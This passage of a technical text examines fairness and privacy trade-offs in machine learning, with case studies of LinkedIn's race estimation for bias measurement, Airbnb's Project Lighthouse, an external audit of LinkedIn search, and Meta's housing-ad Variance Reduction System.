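Only mistakes can make a group's approval rate differ from its base rate, so the difference is at most the group's error rate. If the base rates are 60% and 30% and the approval rates are equal, the two error rates must add up to at least 30 points, so at least one group has an error rate of 15% or more. The gap theorem extends this to unequal approval rates. To limit an outsider guessing the attribute to a balanced accuracy of 55%, the lender must keep the gap in approval rates to 10 points, and the two error rates must then add up to at least 20 points.

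For the census data, though, this bound does not force any loss. The base rates differ by about 20 points, but the error rates of Zhao and Gordon's ordinary network already added up to 27.5 points. Adversarial debiasing cut the gap between the sexes from 18.9 points to 3.2, which would limit the outsider to about 52%, while the overall error rate rose only from 15.7% to 16.6%. A penalty ten times as strong reduced the gap only to 2.8 points and raised the error rate to 20.1%. Much of the 15% loss in the other study therefore probably came from the method and its settings rather than from demographic parity itself.

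### Fairness training and membership inference

A model that hides people's race in its predictions may reveal more about who was in its training data. Chang and Shokri (2020), in *On the Privacy Risks of Algorithmic Fairness*, trained decision trees with and without an equalized odds constraint, again using the game-based method, and then ran membership inference attacks. A model usually makes smaller errors on records it was trained on, so the attacker guesses that a record was in the training data if the model's error on it is below a threshold. Chang and Shokri set a separate threshold for each combination of group and actual outcome, and chose each threshold in hindsight to work best, to represent a strong attacker.

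The attack's accuracy rose most in data on 16,672 law students, with race as the sensitive attribute. It went from 71% to 82% for the subgroup that the ordinary model served worst. In the other tests, on COMPAS, bank marketing data and the same law students divided by sex, accuracy for the corresponding subgroup rose by 2 to 6 points.

Chang and Shokri call such subgroups "unprivileged", which can mislead. In the law school data, the subgroup was the students with the negative outcome in the larger racial group, which made up 84% of the students and was evidently white. The subgroup was about 2.7% of the data. For non-white students with the same outcome, the attack's accuracy rose only from 73% to 75%.

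The cause was memorisation. Fairness training raised the model's accuracy on these white students from 43% to 54% if they were in the training data, but only from 11% to 12% if they were not. The model had about 225 of them to learn from, and it satisfied the constraint by memorising individuals instead of learning a pattern that applied to others. For the same reason, the equalized odds gap fell to 0.2 points on the training data but was still 11 points on the test data, so the model did not become fair for new people.

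Larger trees can store more information, and the risk grew with their size. Fairness training raised the attack's accuracy on this subgroup from 56% to 58% for trees with up to 5 levels of questions, and from 87% to 96% for trees with up to 15.

On artificial data, the game-based method raised the attack's accuracy on the worst-served subgroup from 64% to 69%, while post-processing, which adjusts the model's decisions after training, lowered it to 55%. But post-processing achieved equality by making the model less accurate for people in the other group with the same outcome. The model's accuracy for them fell from 85% to 48% on test data.

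Later studies found that fairness training does not always increase the risk. Tian and colleagues note that the earlier work relied mainly on decision trees. In their image networks, fairness training made the model less confident about most of its training data, and existing membership attacks became less successful. An attacker with access to the model from both before and after fairness training could infer membership more accurately, as with the attack that guessed people's sex.

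*Auditing Fairness-Privacy Trade-offs* is a broader study of five fairness methods, using several kinds of model and ten versions of six real data sets. The game-based method reduced the risk most for random forests, which combine many decision trees, but performed poorly on single trees and neural networks. Post-processing again brought the attack close to chance, but it reduced accuracy unpredictably for some subgroups. The fairness methods changed overall accuracy by at most 3 points, but they changed accuracy for individual subgroups by as much as 33 points.

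None of the fairness methods removed the extra risk to small subgroups. Using simplifying assumptions, the researchers explain that each member supplies about 1/n of a model's information about a subgroup of n people, so removing one person from a small subgroup changes the predictions more. This fits the law school result, where the memorised subgroup was tiny. A lender with few customers from some group should therefore check that a fairer model has improved for new members of that group, not just those in its training data.

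Differential privacy that protects whole records limits membership inference just as it limited guesses about Ruth's group. (Chang and Shokri give a looser ceiling of (e^ε + δ)/2, which exceeds 100% once ε is above about 0.7.) Attribute-level differential privacy sets no such limit, because it compares two tables that both contain the person and differ only in her recorded race. Chang and Shokri make the same point about Jagielski and colleagues' algorithms. A regulator could use one of those algorithms to protect the race column and still leave the lender's model open to membership inference.

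### Guessing who the training data came from

An outsider may also want to know about the training data as a whole. A rival bank might want to know whether a lender's customers are mostly from one racial group. Researchers call this distribution inference and study it as a game in which the lender secretly picks one of two populations and trains a model on a sample from it, and the attacker has to say which population the lender picked.

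*Formalizing and Estimating Distribution Inference Risks* (2021) shows that an attacker who recovered the entire training set would have an accuracy of at most ½(1 + d), where d is now the total variation distance between the samples that the two populations produce. Suppose one population is 30% group A and the other is 50%, and the attacker sees only each record's group. The bound is about 74% for 10 records and practically 100% for 1,000, so it rules out very little for a training set of realistic size.

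Rakshit Naidu's bound in *Fair Finetuning Mitigates Distribution Inference Attacks*, mentioned earlier, is

attacker's advantage ≤ Δ × W.

The advantage is how much more often the attacker guesses a population when it is the right one than when it is the wrong one. Δ is the larger of the model's gaps in true positive and false positive rates. W measures how much group A's share of people with the same outcome differs between the two populations, averaged over the outcomes.

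The derivation is restricted to people with the same outcome, such as those who would repay. Their approval rate is the average of group A's and group B's rates, weighted by each group's share. Switching to the other population changes the weights, so the approval rate changes by the gap between the groups' rates multiplied by the change in A's share. If the gaps are 5 points and A's share is 30% in one population and 50% in the other, the approval rates differ by at most 1 point.

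The proof assumes that the same share of people would repay in both populations. Without this assumption, the bound fails. For example, the two populations could be the groups from the equalized odds example, with base rates of 60% and 30%. The classifier satisfies equalized odds exactly, so Δ is zero and the bound requires equal approval rates, but the rates are 56% and 38%. Naidu acknowledges that differing base rates can leave a gap in accuracy even when equalized odds holds, but treats the approval-rate result as unaffected.

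The proof also replaces the attacker's advantage with the difference in average approval rates, as if the attacker could use nothing else. And it compares one model's approval rates on two populations, while the attacker in the game must guess which of two populations the model was trained on. Suppose models trained on the first population approve 61% of the people in some public file, models trained on the second approve 60%, and these figures hardly vary between training runs. An attacker who has trained a few models of each kind can tell them apart almost every time. The advantage is then close to 100 points, although the approval rates differ by only 1 point. The inequality therefore limits only one signal that an attacker might use, under equal base rates. Naidu acknowledges that stronger attackers could pick up other signals.

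The experiments used yet another signal, the difference in the model's accuracy between the two populations. In one test, Naidu trained a network on the incomes of Californian men, then trained it further on women, with some of the men's data mixed in and a penalty for violating equalized odds. The difference in accuracy between men and women fell from 14.3 to 2.5 percentage points, while accuracy for men fell from 79.6% to 75.7%.

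Most of that improvement came from the new data, since further training without any fairness penalty reduced the difference to 4.2 points. A very strong penalty cut the equalized odds gap to 1.3 points but increased the difference in accuracy to 10.8, and the bound failed in eight of ten runs. The further training also changes the fact the lender wanted to hide, because a model first trained only on men has now been trained on women too.

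It is unclear whether fairness training generally protects this kind of secret. Aalmoes and colleagues cite earlier work as evidence that fairness training makes distribution inference easier. Differential privacy gave little protection in Naidu's test. After training on men with DP-SGD at ε = 1, 2 or 5, the difference in accuracy was still 13 to 14 points, because a model trained only on men learns about men even if any one of them is removed from the data.

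## LinkedIn's measurement of bias by estimated race

LinkedIn uses AI to rank job candidates for recruiters and to recommend jobs and posts to its members. It wants to check these systems for racial bias but lacks race data for most of its US members. *Privacy-Preserving Race/Ethnicity Estimation for Algorithmic Bias Measurement in the U.S.* (Badrinarayanan, Jain and colleagues, 2024), a paper by LinkedIn staff, reports that only about 6% of US members have given their race or ethnicity in a voluntary survey.

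The members who answered the survey may not be typical. Among white respondents, 34.6% held senior jobs, while LinkedIn's estimate for a random sample of all its white US members was 23.3%. The researchers tried to correct for this by estimating how likely different kinds of members were to respond. The corrected results showed the right direction of bias, but Osoba and colleagues report that its size was hard to estimate accurately and that each AI system needed its own correction. The researchers also considered guessing people's race from the affiliations they mention, but LinkedIn didn't want to assign a race to any individual member.

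LinkedIn chose Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), which gives each person a probability for every race instead of a single label. Health researchers developed it to study unequal care, and Meta also uses it to measure who sees advertisements.

### From a surname and a ZIP code to a probability

Suppose someone has surname s and lives in place g. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the person belongs to race r is proportional to

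Pr(r | s) × Pr(g | r, s).

The US census publishes the first factor, the racial make-up of people with each common surname. The second factor is harder to find. For a Black person named Washington, it is the share of all Black people named Washington who live in that particular place. BISG avoids the problem by assuming that surname and place are independent among people of the same race. The second factor then becomes Pr(g | r), the share of all people of race r who live there, which anyone can work out from census tables. Dividing by the total makes the probabilities add up to 1:

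Pr(r | s, g) = Pr(r | s) × Pr(g | r) / Σ Pr(r′ | s) × Pr(g | r′),

where the sum runs over all the races r′. LinkedIn uses tables from the 2010 census and six categories: White, Black, Hispanic, Asian or Pacific Islander, American Indian or Alaska Native, and multiple races.

Badrinarayanan and colleagues give results for imaginary people, including one named Washington in ZIP code 00603, which is in Puerto Rico. The surname alone strongly suggests this person is Black, but BISG gives a 90.5% probability that the person is Hispanic.

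| Race | Share of people named Washington | Relative chance of living in 00603 | Product | BISG estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 87.53% | 1 | 87.5 | 8.4% |
| Hispanic | 2.54% | 371 | 942 | 90.5% |
| White | 5.17% | 1.19 | 6.2 | 0.6% |
| Other | 4.76% | 1.22 | 5.8 | 0.6% |

The surname shares come from the 2010 census. The paper doesn't print the census figures for place, so the third column is calculated backwards from the paper's result, with the chance for Black people set at 1. The same relative chances reproduce the paper's result for someone named Johnson in the same ZIP code. Nationally, 59% of Johnsons are white, 35% are Black and 2.4% are Hispanic, but BISG estimates an 89% chance that this person is Hispanic.

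This calculation doesn't use the survey. BISG is a form of imputation, so anyone who knows a member's surname and ZIP code can make the same estimate, even if LinkedIn protects the survey answers with ε = 0.

### How estimated race distorts a gap

The independence assumption often fails. Badrinarayanan and colleagues give the example of Asian Americans named Kim, who are more likely than other Asian Americans to live in Los Angeles's Koreatown. BISG therefore understates the chance that a Kim who lives there is Asian. Other researchers have found that BISG is less accurate for younger people, possibly because the census tables are old. They have also criticised its six categories as too broad. For example, there is no category for Middle Eastern people. A 2024 revision of the federal standard adds one, which US agencies must adopt by March 2029.

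LinkedIn tested its race estimates, and some variations on them, against members' survey answers. Adding first names barely helped. Replacing ZIP codes with first names improved the average fit slightly but made the estimates worse for smaller groups. The test could cover only members who had answered the survey.

To estimate how a system treats group j, LinkedIn gives each member a weight equal to the probability that they belong to j:

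estimated rate for group j = Σ Pr(Rᵢ = j) × vᵢ / Σ Pr(Rᵢ = j).

Here Rᵢ is member i's race, and vᵢ is the result for that member, such as 1 if a model made an error and 0 if it didn't. A member who is 90% likely to be Hispanic and 8% likely to be Black counts as 0.9 of a person in the Hispanic average and 0.08 in the Black one.

This can give the wrong gap even when the probabilities are accurate. Suppose that, among its 1,000 customers, the lender approves 60% of group A and 68% of group B in both postcodes. An analyst who knows only that postcode 1 is 50% group A and postcode 2 is 10% group A would estimate approval rates of 64.5% for A and 66.1% for B. The estimated gap is about 1.5 points instead of 8 because everyone in a postcode gets the same weights, which averages out the lender's unequal treatment of neighbours.

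The formula can also produce a gap where none exists. In an earlier example, a model approved half of group A and half of group B, but 60% of everyone in postcode 1 and 40% of everyone in postcode 2. Weighting by postcode gives estimated approval rates of about 57% for A and 47% for B.

If the probabilities are accurate, the formula is guaranteed to be correct if race makes no further difference to the outcome among people with the same surname and ZIP code. This condition is awkward for a test of discrimination, since a system that treats people differently because of their race, rather than their name or address, violates it. Surnames help by separating some neighbours of different races. But many members have surnames and ZIP codes that don't indicate a particular racial group, and Osoba and colleagues acknowledge that these members pull the measured gaps towards zero.

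### How the two teams calculate the result

LinkedIn splits each measurement between two internal teams. The testing team handles the race data, and the product team has the results of the AI system being tested.

1. The testing team randomises the survey answers with ε = 4.5, which leaves each one unchanged with probability 94.7%. The team combines these answers with BISG estimates, which it computes afresh for the measurement.
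2. It lowers any probability above 0.825 by a random amount and shares the difference among the other categories. Without this step, a survey answer would stand out as a probability of 100%.
3. It encrypts the member IDs and the probabilities, sends them to the product team and deletes its readable copy. The product team encrypts the IDs again with its own key, shuffles the rows and sends them back.
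4. The product team also sends its own table of encrypted IDs and encrypted results. The testing team adds its encryption to these IDs. The two encryptions give the same code in either order, so the team can match each member's rows in the two tables without knowing who the member is. It then deletes the IDs.
5. The testing team decrypts the probabilities, which no longer have names or IDs attached, and uses them to weight the results. The results stay encrypted throughout, because the encryption allows someone to add hidden numbers and multiply them by known ones.
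6. For each group, the testing team multiplies the top and bottom of the formula by the same secret random number and sends both to the product team. The product team decrypts them and divides, so the random number cancels and only the group's rate remains.

Both teams delete the member-level data and the keys afterwards. Members can opt out of the whole calculation in their privacy settings. In 2024, LinkedIn could process tables of 20 million rows in under an hour.

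### What ε = 4.5 protects

Differential privacy covers only the survey answers in this system. LinkedIn calls its version local differential privacy, but the company has the true answers and randomises copies of them, so members still have to trust LinkedIn with their race.

At ε = 4.5, a randomised answer can change the odds that someone belongs to a particular race by a factor of 90. If a member's surname and ZIP code make her 10% likely to be Black, a randomised answer of "Black" could raise this to 91%. Osoba and colleagues concede that 4.5 is high for a standalone guarantee, and they rely on encryption, deletion and internal rules for much of the protection.

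Those rules matter because the final rates contain no noise beyond that already in the survey answers and the adjustment in step 2. Suppose a dishonest product team entered 1 as the result for Ruth and 0 for everyone else. Each group's rate would then be Ruth's probability of belonging to the group, divided by the sum of all members' probabilities of belonging to it. The team could estimate these sums with BISG and so recover Ruth's probabilities. The testing team couldn't detect this from the data because it never sees the results unencrypted.

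If Ruth hadn't answered the survey, the product team would learn little that it couldn't calculate from her name and address. If she had, the team would probably learn her randomised answer, because a high probability for a group to which BISG assigns a low one would reveal it. LinkedIn requires approval for each measurement, sets a minimum number of records and forbids repeated measurements that change only a few entries. These rules are the main obstacle to singling out Ruth in this way, and randomisation limits the damage if they fail.

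### A stored table of randomised answers

An earlier design would have randomised the survey answers once and stored them in an encrypted table, which authorised analysts would have decrypted to run their tests. LinkedIn rejected this design because it did not want to keep labels that might be false, and because analysts would have worked with readable data about identifiable people. At ε = 4.5, the table would have listed the wrong race for about one respondent in 19 and shown analysts the correct race of the rest.

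But storing the randomised answers would have kept each person's total privacy loss at ε = 4.5, however many tests the analysts ran. The present system deletes the randomised answers after each run, so it presumably draws new ones for the next. If someone extracted Ruth's answer from three runs, at least two of the three would be correct about 99% of the time. Osoba and colleagues describe the randomisation as protection against repeated measurements, but that protection weakens quickly if the answers are redrawn each time.

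### Airbnb's Project Lighthouse

Airbnb took a different approach in Project Lighthouse, which it launched in 2020 to find out whether guests' experiences, such as how often hosts accept their bookings, differ by perceived race. An outside partner records the race it perceives from people's profile photos and first names. Airbnb says that a specialised team at the company receives these judgements only after the photos, names and other details that could identify an account have been removed. Airbnb (2024) said in its December update that it was still using Lighthouse.

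Perceived race suits this purpose better than BISG would, because a host who discriminates reacts to a photo and a name. The partner's impression may therefore matter more than the race the guest would report on a census form.

The privacy method is k-anonymity with an extra condition called p-sensitivity. Under k-anonymity, every combination of identifying details in the table must belong to at least k people. If the table gives the number of acceptances and rejections for each guest, and k is 5, at least five guests must share each pair of numbers. But if all five have the same perceived race, anyone who knows a guest's booking history can learn it. P-sensitivity requires at least p different perceived races in each group. With p = 2, four of the five could still be Black, so guessing that a guest in the group is Black would be right 80% of the time.

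These conditions apply only to a finished table, so unlike differential privacy, they don't limit what someone can learn by comparing two tables or combining a table with outside knowledge. If the people at Airbnb who use the data know the races of four of the five guests, p-sensitivity may not protect the fifth. LinkedIn's method limits how much each survey answer reveals even then, though this limit is weak at ε = 4.5. Lighthouse also needs an outside organisation to look at people's photos, while LinkedIn's system does not.

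### What LinkedIn has measured

The 2024 paper reports two trial measurements, both made without the encrypted calculation. In the first, an estimated 23.3% of white members and 21.9% of Black members held senior jobs. In the second, a hypothetical classifier wrongly flagged 0.121% of white members and 0.126% of Black members. The paper calls these false positive rates, but it divides by everyone in the group, not only by those the classifier should not have flagged. Neither result has a confidence interval, so readers cannot tell whether the differences are larger than chance would produce.

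The June 2026 paper by Osoba and colleagues adds seniority estimates for other groups, ranging from 21.1% for Hispanic members to 23.3% for white members, again without intervals. The table lists Asian members and Pacific Islanders separately and has no multiracial group. This doesn't match the six categories LinkedIn says it uses, so some of the table's labels may be wrong.

The 2026 paper also reports the first measurements of working AI systems. One system ranks members, and the test compared people in neighbouring places on its lists. The ranking would be unfair to a group if its members were regularly more relevant than people from the other group ranked just above them. To get enough pairs, LinkedIn combined Black, Hispanic and Native American members into one group and everyone else into another. It found no statistically significant sign of unfair ranking in the top six places. But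 this grouping could hide opposite effects, for example if the system favoured Hispanic members and disadvantaged Black members.

LinkedIn tested whether the other system, which recommends items to members, served each of the six groups equally well. The groups' 96% confidence intervals all overlapped, so LinkedIn classified the bias as low. Every group's score was below 80% of the score for the full test data. Osoba and colleagues think the groups scored lower because the race measurement excludes people outside the US and people in some states with stricter privacy laws.

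The paper doesn't give the groups' scores or the intervals for either system, so readers can't tell how large a gap the tests could have missed. Checking whether intervals overlap is also a lenient way to test for a gap. Two 95% intervals of equal width still overlap when the difference between independent groups is 3.9 times the standard error of each estimate, although a difference of 2.8 times would be significant in a direct test. The intervals also cover only sampling error, not errors in the race estimates, which may have shrunk the measured gaps.

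LinkedIn checked whether encryption changed the results. On artificial data with known answers, the encrypted calculation was off by at most 0.0003. This is good evidence that the calculation stays accurate under encryption, but the test used random race probabilities, so it couldn't detect errors in BISG.

### An audit without LinkedIn's data

Behzad, Devic and colleagues (2025), in *An External Fairness Evaluation of LinkedIn Talent Search*, examined the LinkedIn tool recruiters use to find candidates. They worked without LinkedIn's permission or knowledge, using a subscription that costs $170 a month. Between December 2024 and May 2025, they ran 78 searches from New York and collected the rankings of about 26,000 people.

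The researchers had no survey answers or home addresses, so they labelled people by name. For gender, they looked up first names in US Social Security records and used commercial services for names that weren't there. They also judged the gender of 5,700 profiles themselves, using full names and photos where available, and the labels matched their judgements 95% of the time. For race, they used software that classifies people by first and last name. Its labels matched human judgements of 400 profiles only 65.5% of the time with four categories, and 72% of the time with two, white and other. The two human judges agreed with each other 88% of the time when using two categories.

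The audit tested a claim in LinkedIn's paper *Fairness-Aware Ranking in Search & Recommendation Systems* (2019). That paper measures a group's representation by its skew, the natural logarithm of its share of the top k places divided by its share of all candidates. If women are 40% of the candidates but only 30% of the top 25, their skew is ln(0.30/0.40), or about −0.29. The paper calls the lowest skew of any group MinSkew.

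In 2019, LinkedIn adjusted its rankings by gender. For each place, its algorithm took the best-scoring candidate from whichever gender was most underrepresented so far. LinkedIn reported that this improved the average MinSkew in the top 100 from −0.259 to −0.011, which is almost perfect balance. Behzad and colleagues found much lower values for gender across 72 searches:

| Places from the top | Average MinSkew | 95% confidence interval | Share of the expected places |
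|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | −0.360 | −0.418 to −0.302 | 70% |
| 50 | −0.278 | −0.338 to −0.217 | 76% |
| 75 | −0.247 | −0.309 to −0.185 | 78% |
| 100 | −0.213 | −0.273 to −0.152 | 81% |

(The last column converts the logarithm back into a share for the worse-represented gender.)

Chance alone would produce part of this imbalance. MinSkew is always the score of the group that did worse, so its average is negative even for a randomly shuffled list. If women are 30% of a large pool, shuffling gives a MinSkew of about −0.2 in the first 25 places and −0.1 in the first 100. The results are strong evidence that the rankings weren't as balanced as LinkedIn had reported in 2019, but they overstate how far the system departs from a random order.

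But chance doesn't explain why the imbalance usually ran in the same direction. In searches for specific jobs, women were underrepresented in the first 25 places in nearly every case, and the imbalance mostly disappeared by the third or fourth page. When the researchers repeated a search on later days, women were also about 7 percentage points more likely than men to drop out of the top 25 and top 50. The audit couldn't determine the cause. LinkedIn's scores also reflect how likely candidates are to reply to recruiters, and the subscription showed only people within three connections of the account holder.

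The researchers found no consistent pattern for race, but they could easily have missed one because the labels were so unreliable. If the groups were equally large and 28% of the labels in each were wrong at random, a true difference of 10 percentage points would appear as 4.4 points.

The audit is compatible with LinkedIn's 2026 results because its clearest findings concern gender, while LinkedIn measured race, and the two studies used different standards of fairness. Behzad and colleagues compared each group's share of the top places with its share of the candidates, which resembles demographic parity. LinkedIn tested whether lower-ranked people turned out to be more relevant. A ranking can pass that test and still put few women on the first page if the measure of relevance favours men.

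### What an outside audit means for privacy

To carry out the audit, the researchers had to store people's names and profiles, label individuals by gender and race, and check the labels against photos. LinkedIn's system was designed to avoid these steps. An employer with the same subscription could label candidates in the same way and use the labels to discriminate. LinkedIn's encryption and randomisation can't prevent this because the employer needs only the names that LinkedIn shows to recruiters.

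Better access for auditors could reduce the need for such labelling. Behzad and colleagues ask LinkedIn for a way to use demographic data without seeing individual records, or at least for the demographic make-up of its members by state or city. They also want more documentation of how LinkedIn adjusts rankings, and test accounts that real recruiters can't see. In *Disentangling and Operationalizing AI Fairness at LinkedIn* (2023), the company said it would explore audits by vetted outside experts.

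LinkedIn has already tried something similar with other data. *Private Map-Secure Reduce* (2025) describes a system through which outside researchers studied 70 million records of posts shown in members' feeds, sorted into 18 industries. LinkedIn ran the researchers' queries on its own computers and returned answers with differential privacy. The system automatically enforced LinkedIn's privacy limit on each query. If LinkedIn offered race measurements this way, auditors wouldn't have to collect anyone's profile. They would still depend on LinkedIn for the race estimates, so any errors from BISG would affect their results.

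## Meta's control of who sees housing advertisements

Meta has used estimates of race, similar to those LinkedIn used to measure bias, to change who sees housing advertisements. In June 2022, the US government sued Meta over such advertisements on Facebook. According to the Justice Department's case summary, *United States v. Meta Platforms*, the complaint alleged that the algorithms determining who saw them relied partly on characteristics that the Fair Housing Act protects, such as race, sex and disability. A court approved a settlement six days later. Meta paid a penalty of $115,054, then the legal maximum, and agreed not to offer housing advertisers any targeting options related to protected characteristics.

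The settlement also ended Meta's use of Special Ad Audiences for housing. This tool looked for users who behaved like the people on an advertiser's customer list, without considering their age, gender or ZIP code. An outside audit found that the resulting audiences were still demographically skewed, because online behaviour contains proxies for demographic traits. Meta's *Toward fairness in personalized ads* (2023) acknowledges that differences in people's interests and activity can still affect who sees an advertisement after Meta removes protected characteristics from its ad delivery models. The settlement therefore required Meta to build the Variance Reduction System, which acts on who actually sees the advertisements.

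### From the eligible audience to the auction

An advertiser first chooses whom to reach, for example adults within 15 miles of a town. The eligible audience is everyone who fits those criteria and has seen any advertisement on Meta's platforms in the past 30 days. Meta samples up to about 6,000 of these people and calculates each group's share of all the impressions (single showings of an advertisement) they received. Someone who uses Facebook heavily therefore counts for more than someone who rarely opens it.

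Once the advertisement is running, Meta compares these shares with each group's share of the advertisement's own impressions. It calls the difference "variance", although this isn't the statistical term:

mismatch = ½ × Σ |share of the advertisement's impressions − share of eligible impressions|,

where the sum runs over the groups. Suppose white users account for 60% of eligible impressions, Hispanic users for 20%, Black users for 12% and everyone else for 8%. If the advertisement's own shares are 70%, 15%, 7% and 8%, the mismatch is 10 points, so Meta would have to move a tenth of the impressions to match the eligible audience. This is the total variation distance again, and it also limits what an impression reveals. In this example, learning that an impression came from this advertisement raises the chance that the viewer was white from 60% to 70%.

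Meta takes gender from users' profiles and estimates race by BISG. It uses a 50% threshold to put people in a single racial category, while LinkedIn keeps the probabilities that BISG produces.

The system then changes the advertiser's bids. Whenever a user is about to see an advertisement, the candidates compete in an auction. Timmaraju, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Fairness in Personalized Ads Using Impression Variance Aware Reinforcement Learning*, a paper by Meta staff, give the score as

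advertiser's bid × multiplier + quality score.

For each user, two small neural networks called controllers, one for sex and one for race, each output a decision on whether to raise the bid. The system raises it only if both outputs are yes. A raise multiplies the bid by a fixed factor, chosen so that it would have put a housing advertisement first in about 40% of past auctions. Otherwise, one version of the system leaves the bid unchanged. The other version lowers it, even when only one output is no, by enough to put the advertisement last about 85% of the time.

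### How the controller acts without race labels

The controller doesn't receive anyone's sex or race. Its inputs are information about which groups have seen too little of the advertisement so far and an embedding of the user, a list of numbers summarising their activity. A separate model produces the embeddings while learning to predict which advertisements people click on. Meta excludes features that contain protected characteristics or derive from them.

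Meta trained the controllers on simulated auctions, using only totals for batches of impressions. Suppose women have seen too little of an advertisement, and the next ten impressions go to seven women and three men. The batch scores 7 − 3 = 4. The network receives the ten embeddings and the total, but not the sex of any user, and must give the users values that add up to 4. Over many batches with different mixes, the best fit gives values near +1 to users who behave like the women and near −1 to users who behave like the men. In use, a positive value counts as a vote to raise the bid for that user.

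The controller estimates people's groups from their behaviour, even though nobody has labelled them. Timmaraju and colleagues accurately describe the method as not "directly" using protected attributes for individuals, but its actions have to depend on proxies. If the embeddings contained no information about race, the controller could not favour one racial group over another. Its success at reducing racial mismatches is evidence that they do contain such information.

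Differential privacy doesn't prevent this. Meta adds noise to the batch totals, but the noise averages to zero, so it largely cancels over many batches and leaves the pattern that the network learns. A Meta employee with access to the race controller could enter someone's embedding twice, first with Black users marked as under-represented and then with white users, and use the change in the output to guess that person's race. Meta could also guess it from the person's surname and ZIP code.

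### What the noise covers

Meta counts an advertisement's impressions by estimated race in batches. For each batch, a dedicated tool estimates race from surnames and ZIP codes, counts the impressions in each group and adds noise to the counts. Meta then adds the noisy counts to a running total. Meta's user database contains no reported or estimated race data, according to Guidehouse's *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2024), the fifth report by the consulting firm that reviews Meta's compliance. If Meta updated exact totals after every impression, each update would reveal the estimated race of the person who had just seen the advertisement, much as the compliance team's exact replies revealed Ruth's group.

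Timmaraju and colleagues write that the noise added to each count in each batch is Gaussian, with a standard deviation of √(2 ln(1.25/δ))/ε impressions, but they don't give values for ε or δ. Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, report that Meta disclosed neither ε nor the batch size, even to the reviewer. Guidehouse doesn't state the privacy parameters but refers to a January 2023 agreement that defines them. Whether or not the reviewer saw the values, the public can't tell how strong the privacy guarantee is.

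The formula also protects less than it may seem to, because its sensitivity of 1 covers only a single impression. If someone sees the same advertisement ten times, her total ε could be ten times as large, and seeing other housing advertisements adds to it.

It is also unclear what the noise is meant to hide. Meta told Guidehouse that the noise prevents "adversarial disclosure or re-identification by any party". Imana and colleagues object that BISG is public, so anyone can make the same estimates. The objection is strong because Meta's noise protects estimates that don't depend on anything a user has said about her race, whereas LinkedIn's protects answers that members gave in a survey. Meta's noise can still help hide whether a particular person saw a particular advertisement, but Meta hasn't clearly explained who might try to find that out from the counts.

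### How noise and small audiences limit control

Meta adds fresh noise to each batch because repeatedly measuring the growing total would weaken the privacy guarantee, but the errors accumulate. Suppose, with invented values, that each batch has 30 impressions, ε is just under 1 and δ is 0.00001. The noise on each group's count then has a standard deviation of about 15 after 300 impressions (5% of the impressions) and 88 after 10,000 (0.9%).

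The controller uses only the direction of each mismatch, so noise matters most when the mismatch is small. If two groups are equal in size and one has received 2 percentage points less than its share, the noisy counts with these values would indicate the wrong direction about 29% of the time after 300 impressions and less than 0.1% after 10,000. An advertisement with a small budget may finish running before the system has a reliable measurement.

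Guidehouse tested the real noise by creating artificial users and advertisements and having Meta process them 30 times. In the October 2024 report, one advertisement's racial mismatch ranged from 3.1 to 14.1 points, although the underlying data never changed. For the most stable advertisement, the range was 8.25 to 8.29 points.

Meta also has special rules for small numbers. If too few people see an advertisement on a given day, it adds their impressions to the next day's race count. It may leave out impressions from audiences that are too small for the privacy method. When noise would make a count negative, Meta records zero. This makes very small counts too high on average, so a group that hardly saw the advertisement can seem to have seen it more, and the mismatch can look smaller than it is.

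### Meta's tests and the reviewer's reports

Timmaraju and colleagues measured how much the system reduced the share of housing advertisements with a mismatch above 10 points, among those with at least 300 impressions. They tested both versions in a simulation and then for two weeks on Meta's platforms.

| Test | Bids the system could change | Reduction for sex | Reduction for race |
|---|---|---|---|
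| Simulation | Up only | 84% | 51% |
| | Up and down | 92% | 68% |
| Live | Up only | 54% | 30% |
| | Up and down | 76% | 54% |

They attribute the weaker live results to the infrastructure that the working system needs and to differences between simulated and real auctions.

The settlement uses a similar measure called coverage, which is the share of housing advertisements whose mismatch is within a set limit, either 10 points or 5. Meta and the Justice Department agreed on targets in January 2023, and the targets rose later that year. The table shows coverage at both limits, 10 points first, for four periods. The figures come from the October 2024 report and three earlier Guidehouse reports, all titled *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2023, March 2024 and June 2024).

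| | Sex, at least 300 impressions | Sex, more than 1,000 | Race, at least 300 | Race, more than 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Target* | *84.8% / 73.4%* | *87.2% / 79.1%* | *74.0% / 52.6%* | *76.1% / 57.5%* |
| May–Aug 2023 | 93.5% / 86.7% | 94.5% / 89.1% | 80.1% / 57.6% | 81.0% / 61.6% |
| *Later target* | *90.2% / 78.3%* | *91.7% / 84.5%* | *80.1% / 56.8%* | *81.0% / 61.0%* |
| Sept–Dec 2023 | 93.8% / 83.8% | 94.8% / 86.9% | 81.3% / 58.8% | 82.3% / 63.4% |
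| Jan–Apr 2024 | 94.2% / 84.2% | 95.5% / 87.5% | 81.4% / 59.5% | 82.9% / 64.3% |
| May–Aug 2024 | 93.7% / 86.3% | 95.1% / 89.0% | 83.8% / 64.0% | 85.5% / 68.8% |

Meta met every target, though sometimes by little more than a point for race. In the last period, 16% of advertisements with at least 300 impressions still had a racial mismatch above 10 points. If the system cut that share by 54%, as its stronger version did in the live test, the share would have been about 35% without it.

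Guidehouse's recalculated coverage matched Meta's figures exactly every time. Guidehouse worked from totals that Meta supplied for each advertisement, so the match confirms Meta's arithmetic but not its data. The reviews also found some faults. In late 2023, about one in ten samples of the eligible audience contained less than three quarters of the people requested, and Meta replaced the faulty software in January 2024. In early 2024, Meta's calculation left out some housing advertisements that advertisers had also labelled as another type, such as job advertisements. Guidehouse concluded that neither fault was large enough to change the outcome.

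Guidehouse also checked whether the noise could have helped Meta pass. In the artificial data for the March 2024 report, coverage for advertisements with at least 300 impressions was about 1 point lower with noise than without it. In October it was about half a point higher. Guidehouse argues that noise is unlikely to have raised the real figures, because more advertisements were just under the limits than just over them, so random errors would push more advertisements over the limits than under them.

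### Tests with hair products and golf

Imana and colleagues, at Princeton and the University of Southern California, tested the system as ordinary advertisers. They bought pairs of identical advertisements and labelled one of each pair as housing, which switches the system on. The advertisements were for a hair product, golf, two universities, insurance and a financial product, because Meta might have rejected housing advertisements that lacked the label. Each ran for 24 hours on a budget of $20.

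To find out who saw the advertisements, the researchers uploaded lists of equal numbers of Black and white North Carolina voters. They chose the Black voters from some parts of the state and the white voters from others, so Meta's report of where an advertisement appeared also showed the viewers' race.

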